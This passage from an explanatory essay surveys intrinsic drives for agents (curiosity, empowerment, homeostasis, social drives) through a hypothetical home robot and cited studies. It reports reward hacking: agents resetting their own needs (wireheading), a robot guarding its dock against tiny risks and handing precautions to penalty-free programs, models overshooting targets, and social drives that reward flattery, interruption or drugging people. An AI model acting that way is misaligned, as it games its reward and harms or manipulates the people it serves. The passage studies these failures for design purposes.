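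With plain errors, the robot's rewards for the latch were 0.5 and then 0.25. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.69 both times, because the error halved on both visits. Halving a tiny error therefore brings the same reward as halving a large one, so a robot could spend a long time perfecting its predictions of one latch.

Hou and colleagues tested several methods in a simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, one extra action freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each method covered.

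| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Pathak's method collapsed, as we would expect from the remote-control argument. Learning progress lost the least. But it led disagreement by 6 percentage points in the noisy version, and its results had a standard deviation of about 15 points across five runs, so the ranking of those two is uncertain. Without noise, learning progress was well behind.

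It did better in a 3D maze with 2,176 positions. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, it visited an average of 1,434 positions, more than any other method tested. Without this noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better.

Rewarding learning progress can also fail when something is learnable but slow to learn, because the prediction error hardly changes for a long period. For example, the robot's microphone might pick up a language the robot has never heard, and a hundred sentences might not measurably improve its predictions. The drive would then reward listening to the language no more than listening to static.

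### Novelty that returns every episode

The rewards so far are all meant to disappear as the agent learns. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, saw this as a weakness, because an agent may have to go back through familiar places to reach unfamiliar ones. Their reward, in simplified form, combines two memories:

r = (1/√n) · min(max(α, 1), 5)

The count n is roughly how often the agent has been in a similar state during the current episode. The factor α comes from RND and is larger for states that have been rare across all episodes so far. The agent therefore needs the two RND networks and an episodic memory, which it empties at the start of each episode.

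Since the second factor never falls below 1, the agent still receives a reward of 1/√n in every new episode for a state it has visited thousands of times. If an episode lasts a day, the home robot is rewarded for opening the same cupboard every morning.

The method uses Pathak's action-related features to judge which states are similar. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. The RND agent did not learn to explore the maze, because stepping back and forth between two positions produced views it had never seen. The Never Give Up agent ignored the colours and followed each corridor to its end before turning back.

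On the Atari game *Pitfall!* it averaged 8,400 points, the first positive score by an agent without human demonstrations or hand-designed features. Its features compare only consecutive observations, so they can miss an action whose effect appears later. For example, a robot that switches on an oven would see nothing happen for several minutes.

### Twenty-four drives in the same agent

Different research groups built these methods into different agents and tested them on different tasks. The comparison by Keller and colleagues is useful because it put 24 drives into one Dreamer framework. Nine were forms of curiosity. Four were *entropy* drives, which reward the agent for reaching rarely visited states, and eleven were *competency* drives, such as empowerment, which concern what the agent can bring about.

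The study also compared three ways to learn the latent state. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current observation. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoded next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the encoded current observation while discouraging duplicate features.

*Zero-shot* tests used a task policy trained entirely inside the world model, with no practice on the task itself. Disagreement and Never Give Up were among the best drives on the 25 control tasks, where agents sensed their own bodies directly and explored for a million steps. In Craftax, where agents explored for five million steps, plain prediction error did very well. However, even the best drive there reached only 51% of the task-supervised score, and many entropy and competency drives did no better than random actions.

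In the *transfer* tests, a simulated walker explored in an environment meant for learning to stand, and its world model was then used for walking and running. Curiosity gave the largest improvement over a model trained on data from standing. The best representation depended on the type of sensory input. With images, curiosity and entropy drives worked particularly well with DreamerV3, but R2-Dreamer could also do well when the agent sensed its joints directly.

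Results were less consistent for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. With RND's world model, the arm opened the microwave in every test. None of the drives led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the bottom burner, at a rate of 20%. The home robot would mostly have to deal with hinged doors.

*Few-shot* tests gave a new policy some real practice on the task. After 500,000 steps in Craftax, an agent with the world model and stored experience from Never Give Up scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

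That comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. Exploration saves about 2.6 million steps on this task, so for a single task, starting from scratch would have taken fewer steps overall. If later tasks saved as much, exploring first would take fewer steps in total from the second task onwards. That seems a reasonable risk for a home robot with dozens of jobs to learn.

Keller and colleagues also checked whether elaborate drives work better than the simple ones they extend. The figures below are improvements over training from scratch, averaged across nine few-shot settings and expressed as a percentage of a task-supervised agent's score.

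| Simple version | Gain | More elaborate versions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the latent state | +17.7% | Pathak's features; C-TeC | +12.8%; +0.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | +19.8% | MAX; CIG | +18.0%; +10.7% |
| RND | +20.1% | Never Give Up | +23.8% |
| APT | −1.7% | Proto-RL | +25.8% |

MAX and CIG estimate information gain from an ensemble in more complicated ways, and both did worse than the plain variance. Pathak's features also did worse than a simpler version that used the world model's latent state. A good latent state may already contain the useful structure. But these environments had no screen of static to trap the simpler version, so the extra features might still help in a real living room.

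The bottom two rows show the opposite pattern. Never Give Up benefited from its episodic memory, and Proto-RL, an entropy drive, has the highest figure in the table. Keller and colleagues still rank curiosity as the strongest family. On a scale from 0 to 100 based on rankings in six settings, the best four curiosity drives averaged 83, compared with 65 for entropy and 53 for competency. They used the same results to choose those drives and the best representation for each family, which probably inflates all three averages.

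Training a policy for longer inside the world model can make it adapt less well during real practice. In the walker tests with images, more of this training helped both before and after real practice. But in Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates inside the model raised the initial score and made the policy adapt less well afterwards. At 500,000 updates, the initial score stopped improving and adaptation got much worse. Keller and colleagues suspect the policy becomes committed to the familiar situations the model predicts accurately.

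### A fixed reference point

Reece Keller, the first author of that comparison, had earlier worked on a drive called 3M-Progress, which compares the agent's current world model with an older, frozen one. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, tests it on a simulated zebrafish larva. The larva first swims freely in a natural setting and learns a model of how movement works there. The researchers freeze this model, called the prior, and put the larva somewhere new, where it learns a second model.

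Hadi, in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, an account of a talk by Keller, describes the reward in words. In symbols, it is roughly

r = |dₜ − d̄ₜ|

where dₜ measures how far the current model departs from the prior, and d̄ₜ is a running average of dₜ that gradually forgets old values. The absolute value means that the fish earns reward for moving towards familiar physics as well as away from it.

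The new setting copies an experiment on real larvae. Experimenters hold the larva's head still in front of a moving virtual floor, then stop the image from responding to its tail movements. The larva struggles, gives up for a while, and tries again.

A simplified calculation shows why the reward could produce this pattern. Let d be 1 while the fish swims, because the prior predicts movement that doesn't happen, and 0 while it rests. Let the average start at 0 and move halfway to the latest value after each step. Three steps of swimming earn 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the fish then rests for three steps, it earns 0.88, 0.44 and 0.22. By then swimming would earn a high reward again, so the fish earns more by alternating than by always swimming or always resting.

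The simulated fish alternated between short bursts of swimming and longer rests. Agents with prediction error, disagreement, learning progress, RND or an entropy bonus each settled into one steady behaviour, such as swimming at full power. Belikov suggests breaking such habits in a different way, by making energy scarce so that agents cannot sustain any single behaviour.

The researchers also compared the agent's network with whole-brain recordings from real larvae. For each recorded cell, they looked for the single network unit whose activity correlated best with it. According to Hadi, 3M-Progress matched the recordings about as well as the brains of different fish match each other, although the agent had not trained on any behavioural or neural data.

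The brain result is weaker evidence than it might seem. Hadi points out that two patterns of activity account for nearly all the variation in the larval brain during this behaviour, which makes a high match easier to reach. The models differ most clearly in their behaviour. Pathak's method never switched between swimming and resting, yet it still predicted about 60% of the neural variance.

3M-Progress is also only loosely a form of curiosity. Even when the current model has nothing left to learn, d changes whenever the fish starts or stops swimming, so the reward continues. A home robot with this drive might alternate for years between pulling at a jammed cupboard and leaving it alone.

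### Language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also tried exploration bonuses in training language models, but there is little evidence that the bonuses help agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) directly tests such a bonus on agents that look up paragraphs to answer questions. The agents earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and, in one version, an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved.

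Training with the plain reward expanded the range of problems the agent could solve more than training with the bonus did. The comparison was uneven because a memory conflict on the researchers' computers ended the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The paper gives a plausible reason the bonus didn't help. Before this training, the model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, so a bonus for variety had little to add. This may not hold for a robot that begins by moving its arm at random.

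Other work rewards variety or uncertainty in a single written answer. *CDE* (2025) uses the average negative log-probability of the words as a curiosity bonus, so answers to which the model assigned a lower probability earn more. Gibberish is also unlikely, so the bonus could reward it, just as other curiosity bonuses can reward watching static. *CDE* therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the size of the task reward. If a wrong answer earns 0, the cap is also 0, and the bonus can only affect the choice between answers that already earn something.

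*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that Pathak's method and RND are awkward at this scale because they need extra networks. It uses the language model's hidden states instead, and gives a larger bonus to answers whose hidden states point in directions that earlier answers have rarely covered. Keller and colleagues similarly found that a simple measure on top of a good representation can be enough. However, neither bonus measures how well the model predicts the effects of its actions, so both are closer to the entropy drives than to most of the curiosity rules in this section.

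### Leaving curiosity switched on

Almost all of this evidence concerns how much an agent explored, or how useful its experience was afterwards. Like Keller and colleagues, Sekar and colleagues tested policies with no reward for novelty. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a world model's curiosity to collect images for a robot's vision system, and evaluates the method mainly by how well that system reconstructs images from a separate test set.

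Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that their novelty reward never vanishes, so a policy trained on it will always be partly driven by it and the exploratory behaviour is hard to turn off. In *Pong*, where a perfect score is 21, a single policy trained on points plus novelty scored −9.4, while a comparable agent without the novelty reward scored 20.9. But in *Q\*bert*, the policy trained with the novelty reward scored about 685,000, compared with 416,000 for the agent without it.

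To solve this, they trained one network to follow 32 policies with different weights on novelty, including a weight of zero, and used the zero-weight policy for the final score. This brought the *Pong* score back to 19.6. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, the policy with the highest novelty weight still scored higher than the zero-weight policy.

The effect of permanent curiosity varied greatly even between Atari games, where any harm to performance shows up in the score. None of these environments included people whom the agent could disturb by exploring, as a home robot might by opening cupboards early in the morning.

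## Competence and self-maintenance drives

A home robot driven only by curiosity could keep opening cupboards until its battery ran out. Designers can add a competence drive, which rewards the robot for being able to affect its surroundings, and a self-maintenance drive, which rewards it for keeping its body in working order. LeCun's list of drives includes both.

### Empowerment

The best-known competence drive is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they describe it as quantifying the options "available and visible to the organism". The definition treats the world as a communication channel that runs from the agent's actions to what it senses afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information the actions could send through it:

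Emp(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

Here s is the current state, A is the action and S′ is the state the agent observes next. I is mutual information, H is entropy as before, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. The first term is large when the actions can lead to many different outcomes. The second subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know which action the agent took.

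A robot stands in a hall with four open doors. It has one action per door and senses only which room it ends up in. If it chooses each door with equal probability, the first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each action leads to exactly one room, so the second term is 0 and empowerment is 2 bits. If the robot is locked in a room, all four actions leave it there, and empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment is also 0 if the floor is so slippery that every action leads to any of the four rooms with equal probability, because both terms are then 2 bits and cancel.

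A television showing static adds nothing to a robot's empowerment because the robot's actions don't affect the static. A light switch, taken by itself, adds 1 bit because the robot can choose between light and dark. It still adds 1 bit after a thousand presses, when curiosity would have faded, and the robot doesn't have to press it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, points out that the action probabilities used to calculate empowerment are not the ones an empowerment-driven agent acts on. Such an agent moves to states where it has many options, whether or not it uses them. It also has to be able to sense the results, so an oven adds nothing for a robot that can switch it on but can't detect that it is on.

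Looking further ahead makes the calculation much larger. With four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. The 2005 definition also fixes each sequence in advance, so the robot could not change course if it found a door shut. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits Capdepuy with a 2011 version covering agents that react along the way.

### Estimating empowerment from images

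The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, repeatedly adjusts the action probabilities until it finds the maximum. This is easy with four rooms. With continuous states, the algorithm has to rely on sampling and, according to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), requires too much computation for a robot to run while moving.

A world model supplies the probability of each next state given an action, but the first term of the formula also requires the distribution of next states when the action is unknown. From the hall, the next image will show one of four rooms. Belikov explains that a simple model, which predicts a single bell curve, would centre it on a blend of the four rooms that looks like none of them.

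Belikov describes a way round this. A network q learns to guess the action from the states before and after it, and the reward is

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

where π is the robot's policy. If the robot picks doors at random, π is ¼. In the hall, the new room gives the action away, so q is 1 and the reward is 2 bits. Behind the locked door, the two images are the same, so q is ¼ and the reward is 0. On average this reward never exceeds the true empowerment, but it can fall well short. If the policy always chooses the kitchen, π and q are both 1 and the reward is 0, although four doors are still open.

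Even an exact calculation of empowerment depends on which states count as different. If the locked-in robot can point its camera in 16 directions and each gives a distinguishable image, it has 4 bits of empowerment, twice what the robot in the hall had when only rooms counted. A designer who wants the drive to respond to doors needs a latent state that ignores camera angles.

### Curiosity and empowerment on ice and lava

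*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares these drives in grid worlds with walls, ice that makes the agent slip at random, and lava that kills it. The agent starts in a corner room and has to leave through a gap between walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by an icy shortcut or by a longer, more reliable route.

The study tested two forms of curiosity: novelty, which rewards rarely visited states, and information gain. It also tested empowerment and two combinations of information gain and empowerment, one adding them and the other multiplying them. The first agent was *tabular*, meaning it kept a table of every position and facing direction and counted what followed each action. Each version ran for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds.

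With information gain, the agent discovered the most tiles but died many times. It kept going back to the ice to improve its predictions and sometimes slipped into the lava. With empowerment alone, the agent stayed where it started and never died.

The formula may explain why the agent stayed. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. On any ordinary tile these actions have three distinguishable results, so the formula gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This holds even when the agent faces a wall, because moving forward then leaves it in place, which is still different from turning. For a tile the agent has never visited, its model initially treats every next state as equally likely whatever the agent does, so the agent appears to have no control there. The starting tile already offers the maximum, so the agent has no reason to leave.

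When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that the ice was uncontrollable. It made more discoveries per death than with information gain alone.

Their second agent, DreamerV3, learned its latent states from images over a million steps. It needed approximations for both drives. For empowerment, the researchers assumed random actions instead of searching for the best action probabilities. For information gain, they compared the latent state the world model predicted with its latent state after it received the next image. Like prediction error, this measure can stay high for random events.

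On the same grid, the Dreamer agent with empowerment explored the whole starting room but never got through the gap. The combined drives still helped, though less than they helped the tabular agent.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents on four simpler kinds of grid, with or without danger and with or without random changes such as moving walls. During this training, the agents were rewarded only by their drives. In new layouts with only a task reward, agents trained with either of the two curiosity drives did better where the world was predictable, and agents trained with empowerment did better where it was random. Combinations of drives generally matched or beat each drive on its own.

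The agents' behaviour during training helps to explain these results:

- With empowerment in a predictable grid, the agent settled in a "comfort zone", often far from walls and lava. In a random grid it kept moving, because standing still no longer preserved its influence.
- With information gain in the random but harmless grid, the agent fixated on the moving walls and rarely reached the goal.
- With novelty, the agent had the least varied observations and actions. Its world model kept changing how it encoded familiar scenes, so they counted as new.

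The result comes from small grids, and nobody has shown that the same combination would work in a real flat. But it fits with Keller and colleagues' comparison, which ranked competency drives below curiosity. A home robot driven only by empowerment might well stay in the middle of the hall most of the time.

### Keeping a quantity near its set point

A robot with a flat battery has no options, so empowerment gives it some reason to recharge. But if it looks only ten steps ahead, it will not detect the danger until the battery is almost empty. A *homeostatic* drive responds directly to the battery's charge.

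Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define such a drive as the distance between the body's current state and its set point:

D(Hₜ) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ,ₜ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Here hᵢ,ₜ is the level of quantity i at time t, such as charge or temperature, and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward is the amount by which the drive falls.

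Suppose a robot has only its battery to maintain, with a set point of 80%. With n = 4, m = 2 and charge measured in units of ten percentage points, the drive is the square of the distance from 80%. Each row of the table adds the same amount of charge.

| Charge before | Charge after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 36 | 25 | +11 |
| 50% | 60% | 9 | 4 | +5 |
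| 70% | 80% | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 100% | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Keramati and Gutkin chose the formula to match animal behaviour. When n > m > 1, it correctly predicts that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. It makes a reward smaller when other needs are unmet. If the robot's motor temperature is also six units from its set point, charging from 20% to 30% earns about 7 instead of 11.

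The robot can't gain reward by draining its battery and recharging it, because the penalty for draining cancels the reward for recharging. Without discounting, however, the total reward depends only on the first and last states, so a robot that spent all day at 10% and recharged to 80% at midnight would score the same as one that stayed at 80% throughout. Discounting removes this problem. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when γ is below 1, the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations.

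The agent can also learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, animals received a cue and then alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the alcohol lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day they received only the cue, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same anticipatory response. A home robot could similarly learn to charge in the afternoon if the resident usually keeps it busy all evening.

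Other proposals use a preferred range instead of a single set point. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) applies such ranges to energy, heat and strain on the motors, and uses a weight λ to balance them against the task. It suggests that task success may then not make up for serious internal instability. If the task reward and the weighted penalty for instability are simply added, this is true only while the reward is small compared with the penalty.

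Homeostasis may even lead to exploration. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* argues that having to stay alive in changing surroundings could lead an agent to develop a world model and explore actively. The argument is theoretical, and the architecture is hypothetical.

### How bounded drives fail

A robot that maximises stored energy always has a reason to get another battery, while one with a set point of 80% charge does not. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. But a set point does not limit how much effort the robot will put into protecting its charge.

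Suppose the robot is at 80% and a power cut tonight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving it at 20%, where the drive is 36. The expected drive is then 0.036. If guarding the dock all night would reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000, it would save about 0.032. With nothing else to do and no penalty for guarding, the robot should guard the dock and then look for an even less likely threat. A penalty of 0.05 for the noise and energy would stop it. However, the designers would have to set a penalty for every such precaution, and a robot able to write software might give the job to a program that doesn't incur those penalties.

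A second failure is *wireheading*, in which the agent tampers with its own reward signal. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave a grid-world agent three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. The task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The drive started at 0.75, so the agent could earn at most 0.75 per episode by relieving it. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero, as if the home robot could set its gauge to 80% while the battery ran down.

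Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs when they could not reset their needs, but in only 2 of 80 when they could. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. The reward did not favour giving up on the goal. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could reset its needs once or twice, still reach the goal, and earn at least 1.46, about twice what the trained agents with the reset earned. Those agents kept their needs low and otherwise behaved almost at random. A likely reason is that resetting the needs removed most of the reward for picking up the key and opening the door, which would have guided them towards the goal.

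At one setting, adding the resettable drive to the task reward reduced success from 11 of 20 runs to 1 of 20. A penalty of 0.1 per reset raised success to 20 of 20, but a penalty of 0.01 raised it to only 3 of 20. Such a penalty helps only if the designers know that the reset exists.

Even without the reset, most agents in one set of runs kept dropping and picking up the key when the needs grew quickly. This relieved one need while the other two stayed high, so the agents lost reward overall.

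### Agents that overshoot

Even with a correct set point, an agent may not learn to stop there. Pihlakas tested this in a small grid world where an agent loses points for eating too little or too much. Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms for about a million steps each, then tested them on new layouts. Their average scores were between −92.4 and −90.7, about the same as random actions (−90.8) and far below simple hand-written rules (+8.2).

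When more food was always better, the DQN algorithm scored 19.9, the same as the hand-written rules, so it could find food but not learn to regulate how much it ate. Training and testing on the same layout raised the best homeostasis score only to −72.9. The language model GPT-4o-mini showed the same contrast, scoring 19.95 when more food was always better and −92.75 on homeostasis, but Pihlakas ran it only once on each.

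*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku using only numbers instead of a map. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a level that also drifted at random. It earned one point per unit added, but lost ten points per unit of deviation whenever the level was more than 10 away from its target.

Both models usually kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels, they sometimes pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o-mini managed both levels for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 above its target of 100. In another run, it added larger and larger amounts, including 325 units in one step near the end, which earned 325 points and a penalty of more than 100,000.

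The models could see each reward separately and had the full history, so missing information doesn't explain the failure. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions. The two researchers selected these runs to illustrate the problem and don't report how often it happened. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so newer models might do much better. But some of these failures took dozens of steps to appear, so a short test would have missed them.

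### Pain-like signals and moral status

LeCun's 2022 paper predicts that agents built to his design will have an equivalent of emotions. These would come from the intrinsic cost itself or from the critic's expectation of future costs. A robot that expects its battery to run out would be in something like fear.

Dupoux and colleagues are more cautious. They write that an agent that processes bodily signals in ways that work like pain or fear in animals would raise unresolved questions about its moral status, meaning whether its treatment matters for the agent's own sake.

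A negative number in the battery table is weak evidence of suffering. Adding 100 to the reward at every step would make every value in the table positive. As long as the robot can't end its run early, every policy would gain the same amount, so the robot would behave exactly as before. Correcting a deviation is not much evidence either, since a thermostat does that. The pain signal that Dupoux and colleagues describe in animals also interrupts plans and can change later behaviour after a single event. A robot with such a signal would be a closer functional match to an animal in pain, but whether that is enough for it to feel anything is unresolved.

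If a drive like hunger is enough for a robot to have feelings, some engineering choices become moral ones. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so a robot with a broken dock could register hunger until someone repaired the dock. People could also attribute feelings to a robot that has none. Dupoux and colleagues warn that users may become emotionally attached to agents that behave like people or animals, and a resident might feel guilty about leaving a robot uncharged even if it feels nothing.

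## Sociality: what a social drive could measure

A robot can't measure how a person is doing directly, as it can a battery's charge, so a designer who wants a sociable robot has to choose a substitute. Researchers have proposed several: signs of joy or praise on camera, progress in predicting people, influence over what they do, the range of options open to them, and the robot's predictions of their feelings. *Sociality* can mean any of these, and they reward quite different behaviour.

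### Detecting company, praise, joy and pain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to supply the formula that LeCun's social drives lack. Byrnes's critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, presents it as a guess at what LeCun might have in mind:

1. The robot records video and sound while it moves about, perhaps at random.
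2. Human raters score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions. Is the robot interacting with people? Are people nearby feeling joy? Is the robot in company? Is someone praising it? Is someone in pain?
3. A weighted sum turns the five ratings into one score:

   S = w₁·interaction + w₂·joy + w₃·company + w₄·praise − w₅·pain

4. A neural network learns to predict S from any frame. The designers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost module, where a higher S means a lower cost.

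Suppose the resident wants to spend this evening alone. With every weight set to 1, raters might score four possible frames like this:

| What the camera shows | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty hall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The resident reading, with the robot beside the sofa | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| The resident telling the robot to go away | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
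| The resident thanking the robot for a compliment | 9 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 31 |

The robot scores lowest by going to the hall, even though the resident wants it to. The resident may be happy alone, but the score doesn't count happiness the robot can't see. The robot scores highest by complimenting the resident, and it scores higher when told to go away than when it sits quietly.

The designers could lower the weight on company or add a sixth question about whether the person wants to be alone. But raters looking at a frame of someone reading often couldn't answer that question. The resident could, but the network is frozen, so the robot's score can't adapt to what this resident means by a sigh or a closed book.

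Byrnes gives a more extreme example, in which an AI straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, and they thank it repeatedly in their delirium. The classifier could score this scene highest for interaction, joy, company and praise, and lowest for pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to believe that an AI with this drive wouldn't do such a thing, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would. He also expects the network to misjudge scenes unlike its training video, and a planner might seek out those scenes.

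### Social interest as a by-product of curiosity

A curiosity drive may lead a robot to people even without a social detector, because people are hard to predict but much more predictable than television static.

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, tested this in a virtual room. A curious agent stood in the middle and could only turn left, turn right or stay still. Coloured spheres moved in the four quarters of the room, and the agent could watch only one quarter at a time. Some spheres stayed still, moved back and forth, or moved at random. Others behaved more like animals or people, chasing each other, copying each other, or approaching objects. One played peekaboo, hiding when the agent stared at it and coming out when the agent looked away. The spheres had no faces, so the agent could tell them apart only by how they moved.

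The agent's reward was learning progress, measured as the difference in error between its current world model and a slowly updated average of earlier ones. It spent much more time on the lifelike spheres than agents with other rewards did, and its final world model was far better. It performed 7.8 times as well as an agent that turned at random in a room with one sphere or pair of each general type, and 13.8 times as well in a room with three random movers and one lifelike behaviour. An agent rewarded for prediction error performed only about 0.6 times as well as the random agent in both rooms, because it kept watching the random movers.

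The researchers made this easier for the agent by using software to supply the positions of the visible spheres, so it didn't have to interpret images, and to identify the interacting spheres for its world model. The performance graphs show only the best five of ten runs.

The agent's interest in the lifelike spheres usually came early and then faded. Kim and colleagues describe the agent as "losing interest" once its predictions became accurate. This is ideal if the drive is only a training aid, but such a drive would be a poor basis for companionship, because the robot would have less reason to spend time with the resident as it came to understand them better.

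In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put a curious virtual infant in a room with a scripted caregiver. The infant could move around and swing two jointed arms. The caregiver responded when the infant pointed at something for five time steps. If the infant pointed at the caregiver, the caregiver played hide-and-seek. If it pointed at a pink ball, the caregiver rolled the ball to it, and if it pointed at a green one, the caregiver threw the ball around the room. Each version of the infant had one of several kinds of curiosity and no social reward, and trained for 20 million steps with three random seeds.

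The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each game.

| Infant's reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolling the ball | Chasing the ball | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| RND (novelty) | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress, as in Kim and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

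Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity alone. The totals support this for disagreement and RND. But only hide-and-seek starts with pointing at the caregiver, and the RND infant started it half as often as the random one. Most of its extra games were ball games, so it may have been more interested in what the caregiver did with the balls than in the caregiver. The infant rewarded for prediction error mostly hit the ball back and forth between its own arms, which it never learned to predict well.

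The learning-progress reward that did best in Kim and colleagues' room did worst here, below random actions. This may be because looking at a moving sphere takes a single turn, while the caregiver does nothing until the infant has held a point, so there is little to learn about the caregiver before then. A designer can't assume that a curiosity drive that produces social interest in one setting will do so in another.

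In a second experiment, which used the disagreement reward, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded, from 1% to 99% of episodes. In lively scenes, infants with responsive caregivers learned to predict the balls and the caregiver better, while those with unresponsive caregivers concentrated on their own bodies.

If the home robot works in a similar way, a resident who reacts to it will become more interesting to it. Snapping at the robot would have the same effect as smiling at it, because a curiosity drive doesn't distinguish between the two. A resident who wants to be left alone would have the best chance by ignoring the robot or becoming less interesting to it.

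### Influence over what people do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, in which one agent earns reward for changing what other agents do:

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here k is the influencing agent and j is each of the others. The first probability is how likely j is to take each action, given what k actually did. The second averages this probability over the actions k might have taken instead, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. Agent k's total reward is a weighted sum of this influence reward and its task reward.

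Suppose the home robot speaks 10% of the time. The resident looks up with a probability of 0.9 when it speaks and 0.1 when it is silent, so on average the resident looks up 18% of the time. Speaking earns the robot 1.79 bits and silence earns 0.04, so the drive strongly favours interrupting, whether the resident looks up in delight or in irritation.

As the robot speaks more often, the reward for speaking falls and the reward for silence rises. At a rate of 50%, both rewards are 0.53 bits, because the robot's silences affect the resident as much as its remarks do. The average reward is highest at this point, so a robot that maximised influence in this example would interrupt about half the time.

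Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games in which agents collect apples. In one, some agents have to clean a river for the group, and in the other, the group can exhaust a shared supply. Each agent does better in the short run by acting selfishly, but all do better if they cooperate. In both games, groups with influence-seeking agents collected more apples than ordinary groups.

One agent gained influence in an unexpected way, by moving only when it was going to an apple. A second agent, which couldn't see the apples, learned to treat the first one's movement as a sign that there were some nearby. The influence-seeking agent had in effect invented a signal that was useful to the other agent.

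In a second experiment, agents could send each other symbols, and the influence reward trained only the choice of symbol. Agents that were influenced more by messages tended to earn more in the game, with correlations of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other. Jaques and colleagues explain that a listener trained on its own task reward can ignore messages that don't help it, so a speaker has to be informative to influence it. They add that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, because listeners then learn to ignore a speaker that lies.

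The explanation doesn't apply well to a resident on the sofa. A person can't ignore a shout of "fire" without first checking whether it is true, and a question takes their attention even if they don't answer it. Jaques and colleagues accept that agents may be able to influence each other through their actions in uncooperative ways.

To compute the basic version of the reward, an agent needs access to the other agents' policies, and a robot has no such access to a person's. In a third experiment, each agent learned its own model of how the others would act and used it to estimate its influence. These estimates were less reliable for agents it couldn't see, so it earned the reward only for influencing agents in view. Jaques and colleagues point out that this could encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people also like to be near each other. A home robot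 with this reward would earn nothing for influence while it was alone in the hall.

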